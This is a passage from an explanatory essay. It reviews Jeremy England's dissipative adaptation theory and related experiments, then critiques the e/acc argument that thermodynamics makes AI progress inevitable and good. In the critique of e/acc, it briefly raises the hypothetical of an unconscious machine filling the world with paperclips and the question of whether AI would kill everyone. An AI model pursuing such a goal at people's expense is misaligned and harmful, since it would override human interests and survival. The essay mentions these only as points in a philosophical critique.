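The other model has two kinds of replicator that grow at different rates and almost never merge. Among outcomes with the same reversal probability, and so in practice about the same total population, those with more of the faster kind are more likely and have produced more entropy. In the plotted case, one kind grows twice as fast as the other. Each copying event produces roughly 100 k_B of entropy, and the faster kind produces only about 0.7 k_B more per event than the slower one. That difference depends on both kinds merging at the same rate. If the faster kind also merged twice as readily, it would produce no more entropy per copy than the slower one, but it would still take over. Perunov and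 colleagues acknowledge that the winner is obvious without thermodynamics, and hope that the same reasoning will help in cases where the winner isn't obvious.

### From the formula to dissipative adaptation

In *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, England (2015) explains the proposed mechanism in terms of energy barriers. A collection of particles that absorbs energy from a drive can cross a barrier too high to cross by random thermal motion alone. If it then releases the energy as heat, that energy can't carry it back over the barrier. Changes of shape are mostly random, but those that happen while the particles are absorbing energy well are the hardest to undo. These changes accumulate, and the resulting structure comes to look as if it were designed for its drive.

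England goes beyond the formula by supposing that a system of many particles has a vast and diverse set of possible outcomes that are all equally accessible from the start. If so, the most likely outcomes in that set must have histories of unusually high and reliable work absorption. England calls this supposition a speculative hypothesis, to be tested system by system. Without it, differences in accessibility could decide the outcome, as they do for A and B.

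Several experiments by other groups seemed encouraging. Under a strong voltage, forty conducting beads in oil tended to form branched structures that dissipated energy faster than their initial random arrangement, much as the silver flakes later did. Silver nanoparticles in laser light formed clumps whose optical resonance had shifted towards the laser's wavelength. In a third experiment, molecules stacked into fibres, and shaking broke the fibres and exposed new ends for growth. This helped a type of fibre that broke easily to compete with one that normally grew faster. England describes the laser result as only tentative support for the hypothesis. In each case the details of the particles also explain the result, so the experiments illustrate the idea better than they test it.

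England is more cautious about the theory than its reputation suggests. Near the end of the 2015 paper, England writes that dissipative adaptation "should seem like too simple an idea to be true", partly because rare paths that dissipate much less than average can dominate the calculation. More importantly, a system that absorbed a lot of work in the past may not continue to do so. A singer's note can make a wine glass resonate until it shatters, and the shards no longer resonate with it. England therefore rejects the general claim that dissipation rates must rise over time.

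### Springs that resonate and springs that snap

*Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) simulates a close counterpart to the glass. In the simulation, 20 particles sit on a line in a viscous medium, and springs between them form and break at random. A force pushes one particle back and forth at a fixed frequency, many times between one change of the springs and the next. The springs can connect the particles in very roughly 10³⁹ ways, and each network has its own set of natural frequencies. A network absorbs the most work when one of these matches the frequency of the pushing and the pushed particle takes part in that vibration.

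Undriven networks had a broad, smooth spread of natural frequencies. Driving them added a peak at the drive frequency, and the peak moved with the drive when Kachman and colleagues changed its frequency within that spread. The driven networks had a different number of springs, but this could not explain the peak, because undriven networks with the same average number did not have one. The driven networks also absorbed work faster on average than random ones.

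Kachman and colleagues then checked whether England's proposed mechanism was responsible. They grouped networks by dissipation rate and compared the transitions between groups. Transitions to a higher rate tended to be more irreversible than transitions to a lower one, and to absorb more extra work as they happened. This is better evidence for England's theory than the final resonance alone, because the theory is about how a structure forms.

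The result depended, however, on the springs being "catch bonds", which break less readily when stretched. Resonance stretches the springs, so a resonating network held together for longer. Kachman and colleagues note that such bonds are possible in larger structures, but that molecular bonds are usually expected to break faster under strain. When they made stretched springs break more easily instead, the drive destroyed the networks that resonated with it. The surviving networks dissipated *less* than random, undriven ones would have under the same force.

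Kachman and colleagues count this as dissipative adaptation too, since the resonating networks had to absorb work to break. That is consistent with the theory, but it shows how little the theory predicts. Someone who knew only the drive and the temperature could not have predicted whether dissipation would rise or fall, because that depended on how the springs respond to stretching.

### Dissipation and how well life works

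Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, address the broader idea that living processes work better the more they dissipate. They write the rate of any jump between two states as

rate = ψ · exp(s/2)

where s is the entropy that the jump produces, in units of k_B, and ψ is the accessibility of the route, which is the same in both directions. For processes A and B, the entropy factor favours B by 148 to one, but A's route is about 534,000 times as accessible. Dewar's formula for the probability of a path had only the entropy factor, apart from the effect of the path's two ends. Baiesi and Maes argue that accessibility is crucial away from equilibrium, and that principles of minimum and maximum entropy production generally hold only in the linear regime close to it.

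One of their examples is kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and is fueled by a molecule called ATP. Using rates fitted to experiments, they raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar. Dissipation rose throughout, but the motor's efficiency, the share of the input power that goes into pulling the load, peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then declined. In their model of a daily biological clock, they varied the accessibility of one pair of reactions. The clock kept time most regularly at an intermediate value and less regularly at a setting that dissipated more.

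These models are compatible with England's formula, which concerns the probability of an outcome, not how well it performs. But they count against treating dissipation as a measure of biological quality. A cell that burned more fuel to move the same cargo would dissipate more without gaining anything.

### How the theory differs from MaxEP

England's formula gives the odds of different outcomes after a finite time, and dissipation is only one influence on those odds. MaxEP, by contrast, singles out one state or path. Perunov and colleagues distinguish their result from MaxEP because it concerns the dissipation in a system's history and accounts for fluctuations.

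In a steady state, the correction for fluctuations removes the effect of dissipation on the odds, because Ψ and Φ are equal whatever the rate of dissipation and so cancel. Work that a system dissipates by repeating the same cycle therefore adds nothing to the odds. Paltridge's method maximises this kind of continuing dissipation, but England's theory gives no reason to expect it to be at a maximum.

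Near equilibrium, dissipative adaptation and MaxEP can even lead to opposite predictions. According to England, dissipative adaptation there requires only that a system produce extra entropy on its way to the steady state, and the steady state itself has the minimum entropy production that Prigogine described. The two ideas also differ far from equilibrium, in the model of snapping springs. If MaxEP applied to those networks, it would favour the resonant ones that the drive destroyed. MaxEP's defenders could reply that the model is not complex in their sense, because its rules are known in advance. Dissipative adaptation needs no such exemption, but only because it allows the final rate of dissipation to rise or fall.

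## The e/acc argument that AI progress is thermodynamically favoured

The e/acc movement took up England's theory and drew much larger conclusions from it than England did. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and who posted as Beff Jezos, wrote the movement's main statement in July 2022 with a co-founder who uses the name Bayeslord. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is a list of short points, which add up to roughly this argument:

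1. England's theory shows that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.
2. Life replicates because more organisms use up free energy faster, and evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
3. Intelligence helps organisms find resources, so the tendency favours intelligence too.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism, which directs resources to the useful ones, is itself a form of intelligence.
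5. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, and intelligence will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach it.
6. People should therefore speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

The Notes do not mention MaxEP. Verdon comes closer to it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (2023), saying that the universe "wants to produce more entropy" and that life produces it better than dead matter does. Verdon credits England there too, but England's theory does not require dissipation to keep rising. England does not appear to have commented on e/acc.

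### Persistence and two kinds of free energy

Verdon put the case differently in July 2026, in an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for the Manifold episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Verdon argues that anything that lasts has to predict its surroundings, become smarter as they grow more complex, and capture free energy to maintain itself and grow. He therefore measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they harness, and calls progress "inevitable" because of a generalised second law of thermodynamics. MaxEP does not come up by name here either.

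To connect prediction with energy, Verdon relies on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose "free energy principle" describes how organisms and other lasting things model their environment. Friston's free energy is a different quantity from the one in thermodynamics:

variational free energy = −ln p(o) + D

Here p(o) is the probability that a model of the world assigns to an observation, and D, which is never negative, measures how far the organism's beliefs are from the best ones the model allows. The term −ln p(o) is the surprisal. If a forecaster gives rain a 1 in 100 chance and it rains, the surprisal is 4.6, but if the forecast was 9 in 10, it is only 0.1. Neither number is an amount of energy. In Friston's theory organisms keep surprisal low, whereas Verdon wants civilization to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as it can.

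*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) presents the free energy principle as a formal modelling tool and relates it to maximum entropy under constraints. Constrained maximum entropy is Jaynes's rule of inference (MaxEnt), not the maximum entropy production principle (MaxEP).

Verdon says only that predicting well and capturing energy are correlated, which is plausible for a hunting animal. But Sawada and Toma (2026), who firmly support MaxEP, observe in *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution toward Multi-body Life* that living things have survived hard times by lowering their entropy production. They compare this with a slime mould whose cells, in poor conditions, gather and turn into spores until conditions improve.

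Capturing free energy also differs from producing entropy as fast as possible. A forest stores sunlight as wood over a century, and a fire can turn that wood into heat in an afternoon. If the aim were the fastest entropy production, the fire would serve it better than the forest.

Verdon told Hsu that papers with colleagues from Friston's school were on the way. None appears to be public as of early December 2026.

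### Physicists who apply MaxEP to civilization

Some physicists outside e/acc explicitly apply MaxEP to humanity. Han and colleagues, who ran the experiments with silver particles, claim that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural" for a long-lived technological civilization. They fit an exponential curve with 1.5% annual growth to about two centuries of human energy use. If that growth continued, humanity would use as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight by around 2600, as much as the Sun's entire output by around 4100 and as much as the galaxy's by around 5600.

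The forecast curve conflicts with other dates in the same discussion, where Han and colleagues expect humanity to reach the first level within 200 to 500 years and the second 3,000 to 10,000 years later. The curve also allows only 1,500 years to spread from one star to the whole galaxy, which light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross. They acknowledge that they ignored relativity and that the dates are only probable. A bigger problem is that the calculation doesn't use MaxEP. It extrapolates past energy use, and any other cause of steady growth would fit the data equally well.

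Sawada and Toma distinguish the entropy that people produce inside their bodies from the "external" entropy that their fires and machines produce. They put the external part at more than 2,000 times the internal part, but a rough check gives a ratio closer to 20. On Han and colleagues' curve, humanity now uses about 16 terawatts, or some 1,900 watts per person, while a resting body gives off about 100 watts.

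Sawada and Toma conclude that entropy production is the goal of nature and that technology is only its medium. They support this with the fluctuation theorem, from which they infer that nature will choose the available process that produces the most entropy. The Notes make much the same inference, but the theorem cannot rank competing processes.

Sawada and Toma's model of human evolution doesn't fill the gap. In it, brain size and the size of cooperating groups increase each other, and Sawada and Toma set entropy production proportional to group size. Entropy production therefore rises as groups grow, without the model maximising anything.

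### Sunlight with and without life

England's theory applies only to driven systems. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the universe as a whole is not one, because nothing outside is known to drive it. It can only use up its free energy and run down.

The essay accepts that the theory applies to the Earth, which is driven by sunlight, so an e/acc supporter can point to that case. But a tendency that exists only in certain driven places cannot be a will of the universe. A strong drive is also not enough to produce life. Mercury has none, although it receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth, being smaller but closer to the Sun.

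The essay also questions how much difference life makes on Earth. Suppose a tree grows on a patch of soil that only light and heat can enter or leave. Its leaves turn some of the sunlight into sugar, which the tree later burns, and eventually all the absorbed light becomes heat. Without the tree, the soil would turn the light it absorbed directly into heat. The same applies to the whole planet, which takes in sunlight and radiates heat. What happens in between barely changes the total. The main exception is that life changes the planet's colour. A forest is darker than bare sand, so it absorbs light that the sand would have reflected.

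Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people are far better at producing heat than a rock of similar mass. But a 70-kilogram boulder in full sunshine absorbs about 85 watts and turns all of it into heat, which is close to what a resting person gets from food. Microbes would also have broken down that food if the person hadn't eaten it.

AI uses very little energy compared with the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres, only some of which run AI, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly two million times as much. Where solar panels supply the electricity, most of the heat data centres release isn't additional, since the ground beneath the panels would have absorbed much of the same light.

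The best reply is that technology also releases energy that would otherwise stay stored. Coal and uranium can lie in the ground for hundreds of millions of years, and using them produces entropy now. So far this adds little, because all human energy use is roughly 1/8,000 of the solar energy Earth absorbs.

Expansion into space could increase entropy production far more. Almost all of the Sun's light misses the planets and may travel for billions of years before being absorbed. Machines that caught it would produce entropy much sooner. Han and colleagues cite SpaceX's proposal to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, which Elon Musk has described as a first step towards harnessing the Sun's full power. This answers the objection about amounts, but it shows only that a spacefaring civilization would produce more entropy than a dead planet, not that we should expect one.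 Whether we should depends on whether there is a workable route to it, and England's formula can't settle the matter without detailed knowledge of that route.

### Black holes, heaters and people

If the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, black holes would be a better candidate than intelligent life. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* reproduces an inventory, published by Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver in 2010, in which the largest black holes hold more than 10^20 times as much entropy as all the stars. The essay also compares feeding nutrients to bacteria with throwing the same nutrients into a black hole, and finds that the black hole always produces more entropy.

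The comparison also holds for machines. Dropping one kilogram of matter into a black hole with the mass of the Sun adds about 10⁴⁷ k_B of entropy. An organism, factory or computer could produce at most about 2 × 10³⁷ k_B from the same kilogram, some five billion times less, even if it turned all of the matter into energy and released it as heat at room temperature.

Verdon could answer that England's theory concerns the arrangements that driven matter can reach, and that matter on Earth cannot easily end up in a black hole. That is fair, but he would be conceding that how easily matter can reach an arrangement can outweigh the arrangement's entropy, and the argument in the Notes does not account for this.

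Entropy production also does not distinguish intelligence from other uses of power. A one-kilowatt computer and a one-kilowatt electric heater produce the same amount of entropy in the same room. Verdon clearly cares about the difference, and in the Manifold interview describes the ultimate good as more intelligence, which a civilization gets by using more power and getting more intelligence from each watt. Verdon's company, Extropic, is working on the second. That is a sensible aim for a chip company, but thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer a watt used for thinking to a watt used for heating. Han and colleagues even speculate that very advanced civilizations will use computers that produce hardly any entropy, and have to add that total entropy production would keep rising elsewhere.

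The theory does not favour people either. Verdon and Bayeslord write that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" AI, intelligence without consciousness, because it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They suggest that consciousness emerges above a certain scale of intelligence, but they do not say how it would help an organism capture energy. If an unconscious machine could build solar collectors just as quickly, England's formula would not put it at a disadvantage. The LessWrong essay makes the same point about a mindless machine that fills the world with paperclips.

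A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* attributes a different answer to Verdon: AI would not kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. That is a reason to hope AI won't kill everyone, but it isn't a reason to expect this unless more valuable outcomes are more likely.

Han and colleagues describe a case in which growth in dissipation would be bad for almost everything alive. A Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, would reduce the light reaching the Earth and make it much harder for other species to survive. They treat this as the same competition effect they saw between vials of silver flakes.

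### Direction and speed

Thermodynamics can favour a change that never happens in practice. At room temperature and pressure, graphite is more stable than diamond, but diamonds last because a very high energy barrier keeps their atoms from rearranging into graphite. The second law does not determine how fast changes happen, so it is equally compatible with AI reaching a given level in 2030 or in 2130.

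MaxEP concerns rates, so it could supply what the e/acc argument lacks if it held for societies. But under MaxEP, a system produces entropy as fast as its constraints allow, and a law that limits AI training is a constraint, like the series resistor in the silver experiments. A society that dissipates energy as fast as its laws allow would satisfy the principle as well as a society without such laws, so the principle can't be used to decide which laws to have.

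Han and colleagues could object that a growing civilization changes its own constraints, as they say when discussing the Kardashev scale. But they warn that MaxEP becomes circular unless one can work out the maximum independently, as they could for their circuit. Nobody knows how to do that for a civilization whose constraints keep changing.

Verdon's main argument for speed is competition. In the Manifold interview, the slogan is "accelerate or die". He argues that a static society dies out because the world around it keeps changing, and that a region that slows down AI will lose to one that doesn't. A civilization that gave up on new technology might also have no defence against an asteroid. The Notes add a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it, which Verdon and Bayeslord take as a reason to let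 many companies and ideas compete and to avoid top-down control.

This is a serious argument, and its strength does not depend on entropy. Its weak point is that selection works only if something survives. Hsu raised this in the interview, suggesting that people who fear AI would accept a lot of variation as long as the risk of disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because suppressing extreme outcomes also suppresses the rare breakthroughs. Yet drug trials screen out many poisons without stopping new cures. Whether AI rules could be as selective is a practical question outside the scope of Fisher's theorem.

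### From a tendency to a duty

Even a proven tendency would not tell people to help it along. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of infant death, which was common in nature and which people fought anyway. Sawada and Toma show how little the physics settles. They believe, more firmly than Verdon says in either interview, that nature's goal is entropy production, and they hope that understanding this will help people to *counter* global warming. (The heat from human energy use is itself a minor cause of warming. It averages about 0.03 watts per square metre, and the greenhouse gases that people have added trap roughly a hundred times as much.)

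Verdon looks to physics for a moral standard to replace hedonic utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. Verdon associates that view with effective altruism, the charitable movement that e/acc's name plays on. Verdon describes pleasure and pain as noisy, biased signals of how likely someone is to persist, as when pain warns of danger. Because chasing these signals leads to slot machines and drugs, Verdon proposes maximising persistence itself, measured objectively by captured energy.

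Slot machines are a fair objection to a crude pursuit of pleasure. But pain doesn't matter only as a warning just because it evolved as one. Most people think pain relief for a dying patient matters a great deal, even though it does nothing to help the patient persist. It doesn't follow from physics that persistence is good, either. Verdon has to add that judgement, just as a utilitarian adds the judgement that suffering is bad.

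Supporters of e/acc have another response, according to a critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. When someone objects that what the universe does isn't automatically good, they reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if nobody can stop AI progress, it doesn't need a movement to defend it. Verdon plainly thinks that people could stop it, at least for a long time. In the Manifold interview, Verdon describes a world government that bans private AI and stifles progress, speaks of a war for space in people's minds, and says the outcomes would have been pretty bad without e/acc's campaign.

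The two positions are compatible if progress is inevitable only in the long run and people can still choose how it comes about. Verdon says something like this, telling Hsu that nobody can stop progress but that people can avoid "unnecessary suffering on the way there". That aim is reasonable, but it relies on a standard that Verdon had dismissed earlier in the conversation by saying that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics.
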